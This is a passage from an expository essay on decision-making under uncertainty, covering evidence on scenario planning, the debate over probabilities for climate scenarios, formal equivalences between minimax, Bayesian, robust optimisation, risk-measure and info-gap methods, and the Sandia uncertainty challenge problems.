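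Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts even though the story can't come true unless every part does. A vivid story about an unwelcome future may therefore persuade overconfident managers to take that future seriously. But Schoemaker had no control group, and a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow.

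Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the control group or from how well the students knew the subject.

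The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, gave them scenario exercises and described the results in a 2005 book. The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to a summary by Econlib (2006). The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened.

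LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, adds that the effect was stronger for experts than for people with only a general knowledge of the subject, stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of no change, and stronger when the scenarios were more detailed. Open-minded experts, whose forecasts were usually better, were more affected than experts who saw the world through one big theory. Experts with one big theory tended to dismiss the strange scenarios and to go back to their original forecasts when shown that their numbers didn't add up.

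Open-minded experts tended to correct the total to 100% but keep much of the shift caused by the exercise. Suppose someone gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% before the exercise, and 70%, 50% and 38% after it, a total of 158%. Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% and gives 44%, 32% and 24%. The probability of the least likely outcome has still more than doubled, only because somebody described that outcome in detail.

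Phadnis and colleagues ran the most realistic of these studies, with working experts and real decisions. At three one-day workshops, company executives, transport planners and other specialists judged which freight projects American agencies should invest in over the next 30 years. They answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after evaluating the projects in one scenario, and after hearing how the projects had done in every scenario.

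Average confidence barely changed. At a port where experts judged 15 investments, it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, even though 70% of the 285 individual judgements changed. A single scenario moved opinions in the expected direction. Of the changed judgements about investments that the group found useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For investments that it found wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who were certain at the start were about half as likely as the others to change their minds.

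At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between specific projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of answers that favoured the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%.

The workshops had no control group either, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two questionnaires. The experts' own votes also helped decide which investments counted as useful, so the result for a single scenario partly reflects the experts' agreement with their own votes. The move towards flexibility is more interesting, because scenario planners hope to encourage it, but the workshops can't show whether the flexible choices were better.

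The best evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, in which participants gave probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned participants to no training or to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows first-year scores for people who worked alone.

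| Training | Forecasts in the first week | In the middle two weeks | In the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

In the tournament, scenario training improved accuracy across all the conditions compared, and probability training improved it more. This seems to contradict Tetlock, one of the researchers, but the training warned people against the errors he had found. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the course taught people to make their probabilities add up, question their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. The tournament therefore supports combining scenarios with probability rules, but doesn't show what scenarios do on their own.

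In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019) looked at scenarios written without such rules. They asked 40 Turkish students what might follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students hadn't been asked for forecasts, but their first scenarios contained up to 17 each, and on average 45% of these came true within six months. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say whether 45% is good. The study does show how easily people describing what might happen end up making forecasts.

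### Should climate scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions in four families. It gave them no probabilities. The following year its main report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need to know whether 5.8 °C of warming is likely or nearly impossible. If the experts refused to say, he argued, readers who probably knew less would make up their own probabilities. He also showed that the share of outcomes above a dangerous level of warming depends heavily on which scenarios and climate models one combines.

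Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements. They argued that future emissions depend on people's choices and that the twenty-first century will happen only once. They also worried that experts' guesses would give a false impression of knowledge. Their argument assumes that probability means frequency, but Schneider was asking for degrees of belief.

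Other researchers did assign probabilities, as Schneider had predicted. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% probability that warming by 2100 would be between 1.7 and 4.9 °C if governments did nothing to limit it. But equal weights are hard to justify. One of the four scenario families contained 17 of the 40 scenarios, so its probability is 43% if scenarios are weighted equally and 25% if families are. The larger number of scenarios in that family was not meant to indicate that it was more likely.

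Researchers had a similar dispute over RCP8.5, the highest of a later set of pathways. The 8.5 is the extra energy trapped by 2100, in watts per square metre. Many researchers described this pathway as "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had followed the pathway to within 1%. Hausfather and Peters answered that past totals are a poor guide to the rest of the century. Defenders of RCP8.5 also argued that strong natural feedbacks could produce severe warming even if emissions were lower.

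The IPCC's 2021 report still attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but it said that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 was low, given recent developments in the energy sector. The scenario set for the latest round of climate modelling has seven pathways, from very low to high. Its designers don't give them probabilities either, but they set the highest pathway lower than before because they consider the old one implausible. Deciding where a set of scenarios should end requires judging what is plausible, which is a rough probability judgement even if nobody writes down a number.

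Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with probabilities by first imagining plausible futures and then forecasting how likely they are. One way to do this is to ask forecasters short-term questions whose answers would show which future is becoming more likely. These forecasts can be scored once the answers are known, which can't yet be done for a probability attached to the year 2100.

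### A Bayesian case for scenarios

French (2015), in *Cynefin*, asks what a Bayesian should do when the plausible probabilities for an event range from almost 0 to almost 1. He uses the management researcher David Snowden's framework, which sorts situations by how well people understand cause and effect. When people understand a situation well enough to build a model and need data only to estimate its parameters, French recommends an ordinary Bayesian analysis. In social systems, people may be able to explain an event only after it has happened. French's example was whether Greece would still be in the eurozone at the end of 2016.

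French suggests fixing the deep uncertainties at a different value in each scenario and running a full Bayesian analysis within each one. Suppose a government is choosing an energy system but doesn't know whether anyone will develop cheap large-scale storage, which would make nuclear and renewable power much easier to use. Experts disagree so much about this that an average of their probabilities would mean little. They may agree much more about demand and building costs if they assume in one scenario that storage arrives and in another that it doesn't. The table gives invented expected costs, in billions, for three plans.

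| Plan | Cheap storage by 2035 | No cheap storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and renewables | 40 | 70 |
| Gas with carbon capture | 50 | 55 |
| A mixture | 46 | 58 |

Each figure is an average over uncertain demand and building costs, so it depends on probabilities, but the table includes no probability for storage itself. French usually leaves the comparison across scenarios to discussion among the people involved. Sometimes one plan does well in every column, or the group can drop a plan that does badly in all of them. In this table, no plan is at least as good as another in both columns, so the group can't drop any of them on these figures alone.

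In an ordinary Bayesian model, the data can lead the posterior to the truth only if the list of possibilities includes the truth or something close to it. French does not assume this of a set of scenarios, so more data won't necessarily favour the right scenario, since all of them may be wrong. A group may even discuss a future that everyone considers practically impossible, such as one in which all nations agree on drastic carbon cuts, because it is informative.

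To find out someone's probability for an event, an analyst may ask them to compare a bet on the event with a bet on a wheel of fortune. If the person is equally happy to bet on high demand or on the wheel stopping in a sector that covers 30% of it, their probability of high demand is 30%. The usual Bayesian theory builds this wheel into a single model, so separate scenarios would each have their own wheel, and nothing would guarantee that the figures in the table are on the same scale. French solves this by defining one wheel outside all the scenarios, which makes the figures comparable without implying that the scenarios are equally likely.

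French admits that the method is demanding. Experts have to say what they would believe in a world they don't expect to see, and analysts can't easily check their answers against reality. Some decision makers have found the method harder to interpret than an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

### Using a model to explain rather than predict

Planners also use scenarios to run large computer models of energy systems, and they often present the results as forecasts or recommendations. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, argue that the evidence can't support this. Early models gave solar power almost no role, though it is now central to energy planning. They object that planners gave such projections too much authority, not that modellers failed to foresee solar's growth.

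A few scenarios cover very little of what might happen. If ten factors can each be low, medium or high, there are 59,049 combinations. Only one has every factor at its middle value, and as the number of factors grows, most of the others get further away from it. Adding factors also makes extreme values more likely. With 250 independent, normally distributed factors, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is more than three standard deviations from its average. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that the real problem is usually smaller, because many factors move together or hardly affect the result.

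They recommend using models to find explanations that people can test without the model. In one of their examples, nuclear plants that could store heat replaced more wind power, batteries and gas in a model than plants without storage did. The modellers found the reason in the hourly results. With a larger turbine, a plant can save its heat for the hours when people use the most electricity, which leaves the middle of the day to cheap solar power and reduces the need for batteries.

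Before accepting an explanation for a model's result, modellers should try to show that the result comes from a bug, their choice of data or the way they represented the system. They should also look for other explanations.

This is good advice for researchers, but governments usually need more than an explanation. In one hypothetical example, Elder and colleagues replace the prediction that a policy will increase onshore wind power by 20% to 50% with the explanation that it lowers interest rates and so makes wind power cheaper. The explanation is safer, but a finance ministry would still have to decide how much to spend. Elder and colleagues call their principles idealistic and accept that decision makers often need simple recommendations quickly. They know of no study, including their own, that follows all the principles.

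### From scenarios to a decision

Some decisions require an estimate of how often something happens. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 parts and pays $50 for each one that fails. If one part in a hundred fails, the bill is $5,000, and if one in ten fails, it is $50,000. The manufacturer can use these two scenarios to see how much cash it might need, but not to work out how much to add to the price of each part to cover the average bill. That requires an estimate of the failure rate.

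Scenarios also give no guarantee about the cases between them. If losses always grow as conditions worsen, the loss in the most severe scenario is an upper limit for milder ones. Otherwise, the largest loss may lie between the tested cases. For example, a bank that tests only a crash and a boom would miss the risk from a contract it sold that loses money in a calm market.

Scenario analysis may also miss a danger that nobody chose to test. In the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022, long-term interest rates fell. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a rapid rise in rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet part of the annual test, but a scenario of falling rates would not have revealed this weakness. Robust decision making can help because it searches for the conditions that cause failure instead of relying on someone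 to think of them. However, it searches only the factors and ranges that analysts put into the model.

People need a further rule to choose between plans, and three rules applied to the same costs in the energy table lead to three different choices. Maximin selects gas with carbon capture, because its worst cost of 55 is the lowest. Minimax regret selects the mixture. A planner who gives cheap storage a probability of 80% and minimises expected cost would choose nuclear and renewables.

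The group can narrow the disagreement without agreeing on a probability of cheap storage. Gas has the lowest expected cost if that probability is below 43%, nuclear and renewables if it is above 67%, and the mixture in between. Experts who estimate 50% and 60% would therefore both choose the mixture. Experts who estimate 20% and 80% would choose different plans, and the group would know to investigate whether cheap storage is coming.

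## When are two of these tools the same calculation?

In the energy example, a planner using maximin and a planner who thinks cheap storage unlikely both choose gas with carbon capture, but they might disagree if the costs were different. Other pairs of tools reduce to the same formula under certain conditions, so they agree on every problem that meets those conditions.

### Minimax estimates and least favourable priors

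Suppose an engineer sees x successes in n independent trials and wants to estimate the true success rate θ. The risk of an estimator at a given θ is its average squared error over repeated samples. The usual estimate, x/n, has a risk of θ(1 − θ)/n, which reaches its maximum of 1/(4n) at θ = 0.5. A minimax estimator has the smallest possible maximum risk.

A Bayesian with a Beta(a, b) prior would use the posterior mean, (x + a)/(n + a + b). Its risk is

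[a² + (n − 2a(a + b))θ + ((a + b)² − n)θ²] / (n + a + b)².

Lecture notes from Lund University use this formula to find the prior that makes the risk the same for every true rate θ. The terms in θ and θ² vanish if (a + b)² = n and 2a(a + b) = n, so a = b = √n/2. The estimate is then (x + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²).

A Bayes estimator with constant risk is minimax, meaning that no other estimator has a lower maximum risk, as notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain. Under squared error, the Bayes estimator is the posterior mean, which has the lowest average risk under the prior. If its risk is constant, its maximum risk equals that average. Any other estimator has an average risk at least as high, and its maximum risk can't be lower than its average. Statisticians call the prior least favourable because no other prior leaves a Bayesian with a higher average risk.

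With 60 successes in 100 trials, the minimax estimate uses a Beta(5, 5) prior and equals 65/110, or 0.591, compared with 0.60 for x/n. Its largest risk is 0.0021, compared with 0.0025 for x/n, but x/n has the lower risk whenever the true rate is below 0.29 or above 0.71. For the engineer whose 20 parts all passed, the minimax estimate of the failure rate is 0.091, about twice the posterior mean of 0.045 under a uniform prior.

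The answer also depends on how one measures errors. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count for more when the true rate is near 0 or 1. The risk of x/n is then 1/n for every θ, while the risk of the posterior mean under any fixed Beta prior grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the estimator that gave 0.591 has about 200 times the risk of x/n. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, notes that x/n is minimax under this loss. Under the same loss, x/n is also the Bayes estimator for a uniform prior, so the equivalence still holds, but with a different prior and a different answer, 0.60. For some other losses the minimax estimator has no simple formula. *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances*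 (2016) describes a case in which a computer has to search for the least favourable prior.

Maximin choices between a few fixed options do not always match a prior. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* gives this example:

| Option | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 1 |

Maximin selects A, which never pays less than 5. A Bayesian certain of state 1 would choose C, and one certain of state 2 would choose B, but one who gives state 1 a probability between one half and two thirds also chooses A. If A paid 5 in both states, maximin would still select it, but no Bayesian would, because for every probability of state 1 either B or C is better on average. The two methods can agree again if the planner is allowed to choose by lottery. Maximin then picks B two times in three and C otherwise, which pays 5.67 on average in either state,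 more than A's 5. A Bayesian who gives state 1 a probability of 7/12 would accept the same lottery, because B and C each have an expected payoff of 5.67.

### An ellipse of errors and a normal distribution

Robust optimisation requires a plan to satisfy a condition in every case considered, while a chance constraint requires this only with a stated probability. For a single linear constraint, the two can be the same calculation.

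Suppose a truck has to carry 40 units of product A and 40 of product B. The estimated weights are 10 and 15 kg per unit, for a total of 1,000 kg. The estimates may be wrong by an amount that is the same for every unit of a product. These errors have standard deviations of 0.3 kg for A and 0.4 kg for B, and they are independent. If u and v are the errors measured in standard deviations, the load weighs

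1,000 + 40 × 0.3u + 40 × 0.4v = 1,000 + 12u + 16v.

A planner who uses robust optimisation might require the load to stay within the truck's limit for all errors with u² + v² ≤ k². This set is an ellipse when the errors are in kilograms. The largest value of 12u + 16v in the set is k√(12² + 16²), or 20k, which occurs when u and v are in the ratio 12 to 16. So the truck's limit must be at least 1,000 + 20k.

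A planner who uses a chance constraint might treat u and v as independent standard normal variables. The load is then normal with a mean of 1,000 kg and a standard deviation of 20 kg. It has at least a 95% probability of staying within the truck's limit if that limit is at least 1,000 + 20 × 1.645, or about 1,033 kg. If k = 1.645, both planners need a truck with the same limit.

The argument works for any number of uncertain coefficients. If the plan is x, the coefficients have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the limit is b, both methods require

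μᵀx + k√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b,

where k is the radius of the ellipsoid for one method and the normal quantile for the other. The required probability must be at least one half, since a radius can't be negative. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, derives the worst case over an ellipsoid for an investment problem.

Under the normal distribution, the true weights lie inside the ellipse only 74% of the time. The load still stays within the limit 95% of the time, because many errors outside the ellipse make it lighter. With ten products and the same k, the true weights would lie inside the ellipsoid only about 1% of the time, yet the load would still be within the limit 95% of the time. A planner who enlarged the ellipsoid until it contained the true weights 95% of the time would need k = 4.28, and this one constraint would then hold with a probability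 of about 99.999%.

The match also depends on the normal distribution. If the planner knows only the mean and standard deviation of the load, the probability of exceeding 1,033 kg could be as high as 27%. To keep it at or below 5% for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, k has to be √19, or about 4.36, which raises the truck's limit to 1,087 kg. *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) places methods that allow for many distributions between worst-case optimisation over a set and optimisation under one known distribution.

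The equivalence holds for one constraint at a time. If a planner loads two trucks this way and their errors are independent, the chance that both are within their limits is about 90%.

### Risk measures and interval bounds

Banks also use a number that is both an average and a worst case. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated share of the worst outcomes. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), set out four conditions for a sensible measure of risk:

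- A position that loses at least as much as another in every outcome is at least as risky.
- Adding a sum of cash lowers the risk by that sum.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- The risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

"Coherent Measures of Risk" (Artzner et al., 1999) proves that, for a finite list of outcomes, any risk measure that meets the paper's four coherence conditions equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. The cost of the cheapest superhedge, a portfolio that covers a liability in every outcome, has the same form.

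Suppose a bank faces ten equally likely losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 and 40 million. The expected shortfall for the worst 20% is the average of 20 and 40, or 30 million. Suppose the bank then doubts its probabilities and considers any others that give no outcome more than 50%, which is five times its estimate. The expected loss is highest when the losses of 20 and 40 million each have a probability of 50%, which again gives 30 million. In general, the two calculations match when the cap on each probability is the estimated probability divided by the share of worst outcomes.

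| Highest probability allowed for any outcome | Highest expected loss (millions) | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | Ordinary expected loss |
| 40% | 25.6 | Expected shortfall, worst 25% |
| 50% | 30 | Expected shortfall, worst 20% |
| 100% | 40 | Largest loss |

Value at risk, the loss that a bank has only a stated small probability of exceeding, has no such equivalent because it can violate the condition on combining positions. If a loan has a 4% chance of losing 100, its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. Two such independent loans together have a 7.8% chance of losing at least 100, so their combined value at risk is 100.

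The last row of the table is an interval bound, because if a quantity is known only to lie in an interval, its highest possible expected value is the interval's upper limit. The same is true of quantities calculated from such inputs. If two resistors in parallel are each between 90 and 110 ohms, the upper interval bound on their combined resistance is 55 ohms, which is also the highest expected resistance under any joint distribution on those ranges.

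Assuming independence does not tighten this bound on the average. Ten parts with independent errors of up to 0.1 mm can still have an expected total error of 1.0 mm, because every part might be 0.1 mm too long, and constant errors are independent of each other. Information about the average errors does help, because it rules that case out. Owhadi and Scovel illustrate the general calculation with clay on a seesaw. If a quantity between 0 and 1 has a mean of at most m, the probability that it reaches a higher level a is at most m/a.

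Like the superhedge, expected shortfall ignores any outcome the bank left off its list, because five times a probability of zero is still zero.

### Two ways to justify the lasso

Lasso regression, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds to the squared errors a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero. Modellers use it when they have many possible predictors and expect few to matter.

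A Bayesian can get the same answer from a Laplace prior, whose density for a coefficient β is proportional to exp(−|β|/τ). If the ordinary least-squares estimate is b with standard error s, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

−(β − b)²/(2s²) − |β|/τ.

The posterior mode is the lasso estimate. With b = 3, s = 1 and τ = 0.5, the mode is b − s²/τ = 1. If b were 1.5, the mode would be exactly zero.

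Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor showed that a worst-case calculation with no prior also leads to the lasso. Suppose the recorded values of a predictor contain errors whose total size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most c. An error of this size changes the residuals by at most c|β|. In the worst case it adds to them directly, so the size of the residuals becomes

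√(sum of squared residuals) + c|β|.

The coefficient that minimises this expression is also a lasso estimate. With several predictors, each has its own term, provided the errors in each have a separate limit.

The residual term here is the square root of the usual sum of squares, so the conversion between c and τ depends on the data. Suppose there are 50 observations, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the predictor values have a total size of 1, and the least-squares residuals have a sum of squares of 49. Allowing for errors in the predictor of up to 27% of its size then gives the same estimate as the prior did, 1 instead of the least-squares estimate of 3.

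With 200 similar observations, the standard error falls to 0.5. If the least-squares estimate is still 3, the same Laplace prior gives 2.5, because the data now outweigh the prior. The worst-case estimate remains about 1 if the predictor's errors can still be 27% of its size, because more observations don't make a faulty measuring instrument more accurate.

The Bayesian justification also applies only to the posterior mode. In the case where the lasso estimate is zero, the coefficient has a 77% posterior probability of being positive, no probability of being exactly zero, and a posterior mean of 0.43. A Bayesian who wanted the smallest average squared error would report 0.43, so someone who reports zero needs another reason, such as wanting a model with few predictors.

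### Is info-gap theory maximin under another name?

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for people who have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it may be. Ben-Haim (2004), in *Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps*, surrounds the estimate with nested sets that grow with a number α, the horizon of uncertainty. The decision maker chooses a minimum acceptable result. A decision's robustness is the largest α for which every value in the set still gives an acceptable result. The theory ranks decisions by robustness, highest first, and doesn't assign probabilities.

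Sniedovich simplifies one of Ben-Haim's examples to two assets. The estimated payoffs are 16 and 14 per unit of money invested, and the investor needs at least 10. The sets are circles of radius α around the point (16, 14). If the investor puts a share d in the first asset, the worst payoff in the circle is

16d + 14(1 − d) − α√(d² + (1 − d)²).

Robustness is the α at which this falls to 10. It is highest, at 7.21, when 60% of the money is in the first asset.

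Sniedovich proved that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim has described it as "radically different" from other theories of decision under uncertainty. In the maximin version, the investor chooses both the portfolio and α, and scores α if the payoff is at least 10 at every point in the circle and zero otherwise. Maximin then selects the portfolio with the largest circle that contains no failure, which is the portfolio that info-gap theory recommends.

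Ben-Haim (2015), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that maximin and info-gap theory can lead to different decisions. Suppose the investor thinks the estimates could be off by up to 5 and needs a payoff of 14. Maximin selects the 60% portfolio over the first asset alone, because the portfolio's worst payoff is 11.6 and the first asset's is 11. Neither guarantees 14 for errors up to 5, but the first asset alone pays at least 14 for errors up to 2, and the 60% portfolio only for errors up to 1.7. Info-gap theory therefore selects the first asset.

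Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe this choice as maximin by supposing that the investor expects errors of at most 2. But an investor who expects errors of up to 5 can't change that belief to suit the method. *Monetary policy under uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, Akram and Eitrheim, 2007) calls this an "observational equivalence" that leaves a "behavioral difference".

*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) had already answered an earlier version of Ben-Haim's document. Ben-Haim's comparison works only because it fixes α in the maximin model. Sniedovich is right that the info-gap and maximin models always agree if the decision maker chooses α along with the decision. But Ben-Haim does show that info-gap theory differs from maximin over a fixed set, which is how most people would apply maximin.

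Sniedovich's other objection, that the analysis checks for failures only near the best estimate, matters more in practice. Suppose the estimate of some quantity is 50 and it could be anything from 0 to 100. Plan A works only between 47 and 53. Plan B works everywhere except between 52 and 53. Plan A has a robustness of 3 and plan B a robustness of 2, so plan A ranks higher under info-gap theory, although plan B works over almost the whole range.

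Ben-Haim answers that the family of sets usually has no outer limit, and that the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be before the decision fails, without assuming the estimate is correct. But that answer doesn't help someone choosing between plans A and B, because it gives no reason to care more about small errors than large ones.

A probability distribution could supply that reason. Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions the more robust decision is also more likely to succeed. In the two-asset example, if the payoffs are independent and normal around the estimates, with the same standard deviation, the chance of getting at least 10 is highest at the same 60% share. With a standard deviation of 5, that chance is 92.5%. The calculation is the same as for the truck, with the radius as the unknown.

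So the method may be persuasive only because people imagine such a distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, discuss this challenge to the similar rule used in robust decision making. Ben-Haim and Sniedovich have not settled their dispute. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, objects that a 2019 chapter by Ben-Haim still disputes the proof. He also calls info-gap robustness a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a measure that engineers and mathematicians have used since about 1960.

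### What the equivalences prove

When two methods reduce to the same formula, anyone who accepts the assumptions of either has to accept the same answer. But the reasons for that answer may differ, and so may the evidence that would undermine it.

For example, two planners may both choose the truck with a limit of 1,033 kg, one because they believe the errors are normal and the other because the supplier guarantees that the errors lie inside the ellipse. Suppose the products are then weighed, and each unit of A is 0.6 kg too heavy while B is exactly as stated. The load is 1,024 kg, still within the truck's limit. But the error in A is two standard deviations, which is outside the ellipse, so the supplier's guarantee was false. The planner who believed the errors were normal has little reason to change their mind, since they expected errors outside the ellipse 26% of the time.

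A prior that reproduces a worst-case rule need not represent anyone's belief. The least favourable prior for 100 trials, Beta(5, 5), gives a 95% probability that the success rate is between 0.21 and 0.79. For 10,000 trials it is Beta(50, 50), which narrows the range to between 0.40 and 0.60. Nobody becomes more confident that a success rate is near one half because they plan to do more trials. A Beta prior also can't be estimated from a single set of trials by choosing the one that makes the observed number of successes most probable, which is a common method. Nguyen and colleagues proved that no best choice exists, because the fit keeps improving as the prior narrows around the observed success rate, x/n.

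Different priors can give the same estimator. Hoff notes that for n trials the estimator depends only on the prior averages of θ, θ² and so on up to the power n + 1. For a single trial, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior therefore gives the same estimates as a prior that puts half the probability on a success rate of 0.146 and half on 0.854, though the two would represent very different beliefs.

Researchers often use least favourable priors only as a means of calculation. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) gives two ways to compute a minimax estimator. One minimises the largest risk directly, and the other finds the least favourable prior and then takes its Bayes estimator. Abraham Wald's complete class theorems show that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule (one whose risk can't be lowered for some parameter values without raising it for others) is a Bayes rule or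 a limit of Bayes rules. The theorems don't show that the priors represent anyone's beliefs.

Larger samples generally bring frequentist and Bayesian estimates together, but they make the worst-case rule harder to justify. With 6,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the minimax estimate is 0.599, almost the same as x/n. But the minimax estimator has the lower risk only if the true rate is between 0.43 and 0.57. *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin* (2012) describes a more extreme case, in which tosses are sometimes recorded incorrectly. There the minimax estimator slightly lowers the largest risk but has a much higher risk for most other values of the true rate.

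An equivalence is still useful for checking a decision, because it shows what someone would have to believe to make the same decision by another method. In the disaster example, expected cost justifies the very high level of protection only for someone who gives the fifth scenario a probability above 86%. If nobody on the planning committee believes that, the committee needs another reason to spend the $12 million, such as a legal duty to cap the damage.

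## What happens when different methods are given the same problem?

Two methods that reduce to the same formula must give the same answer. On a real project, though, analysts also interpret the information they are given, run the calculation and decide what to report. Several organisations have given the same problem to many teams to see how much their answers would differ.

### One expression, 22 papers

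In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop in Albuquerque on how to represent ignorance. *Challenge problems* (Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues, 2004) set out exercises for the participants. Most involve finding the uncertainty in y = (a + b)^a, given different kinds of information about a and b. Ferson and colleagues, who summarised the results, explain why the organisers kept the problems so simple. If people with radically different views gave the same answers, their debates could count as "purely philosophical", but if the answers differed enough to change a decision, analysts would have to settle which approach to use.

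In the first problem, a is between 0.1 and 1 and b is between 0 and 1. The basic interval rules give a range from 0.1 to 2. The lower limit is too low because it uses 0.1 for the first a and 1 for the second. For any given a, the expression is smallest when b is 0, which leaves a^a. The minimum of a^a is 0.692, at a = 1/e (about 0.368). The maximum is 2, when a and b are both 1, so the true range is 0.692 to 2.

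An analyst who prefers probabilities might give a and b independent uniform distributions and run a Monte Carlo calculation. The average of y is 1.08, and 90% of the results lie between 0.77 and 1.59. If a value above 1.9 would start a fire, this analyst reports a 0.24% probability of fire, while an analyst who uses intervals reports only that a fire is possible. As in the poll of risk analysts about A + B, the difference comes from the uniform distributions, which the first analyst added to the problem.

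| How the analyst treats the two ranges | Reported range of y |
|---|---|
| Basic interval rules | 0.1 to 2 |
| Exact range | 0.692 to 2 |
| Only the four combinations of end values | 0.794 to 2 |
| Random sampling, smallest and largest result in one team's answer | About 0.70 to 1.98 |
| Uniform distributions, middle 90% of results | 0.77 to 1.59 |

Almost every paper that answered this problem gave the exact range, although the teams used different theories. Some used probability boxes, and others used sets of probability distributions or evidence theory, which assigns probability to whole ranges rather than to single values. When each input is known only as a range, all of these theories reduce to interval analysis. Two papers gave 0.79 as the lower limit because they tried only the end values of a and b. *An exploration of alternative approaches to the representation of uncertainty* (Oberkampf,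 Helton and Johnson, 2003) compared several theories on the same problems, and its random sampling just missed both ends of the range. Better calculation would remove these differences.

The agreement shows that several alternatives to ordinary probability theory match in the simplest case, but it doesn't show that the dispute between their supporters and probabilists is purely philosophical. Seven of the workshop's 22 papers answered none of the problems. The risk analyst Roger Cooke called the problems "bizarre" and thought that experts' subjective probabilities would be enough for any real one. O'Hagan and Oakley answered the first problem but added information to it, so nobody can compare their answer with the others. Ferson and colleagues accept that the choice of who attended may have guaranteed the consensus. Anyone who answers the first problem as set has already accepted that a person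 might know only a range, which O'Hagan denies.

Ben-Haim declined for a different reason, arguing that nobody can model uncertainty usefully without knowing what decision the model is for. He analysed the same expression with his own input ranges to find how far a and b could stray from their estimates before the error in y exceeded a level the user could tolerate. That is a different question, so his results would not have matched the others even with the same inputs.

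### Where the answers split

Oberkampf and colleagues warned that only the first problem had a provably correct answer. In the second, four equally credible sources each give a range for b. In one version the ranges are nested: 0.6 to 0.8, 0.4 to 0.85, 0.2 to 0.9, and 0 to 1. In another they conflict, with one source giving 0.6 to 0.8 and another giving 0.1 to 0.4.

The table shows the lowest and highest possible averages of y from three papers, one by Igor Kozine and Lev Utkin, one by Gert de Cooman and Matthias Troffaes, and one by Ferson and Janos Hajagos. It also covers two later problems, in which b has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed).

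| What the analyst knows about b | Kozine and Utkin | De Cooman and Troffaes | Ferson and Hajagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.69 to 2.00 |
| Four nested ranges | 0.93 to 1.84 | 0.96 to 1.80 | 0.84 to 1.89 |
| Four ranges, some conflicting | 0.93 to 1.52 | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.83 to 1.73 |
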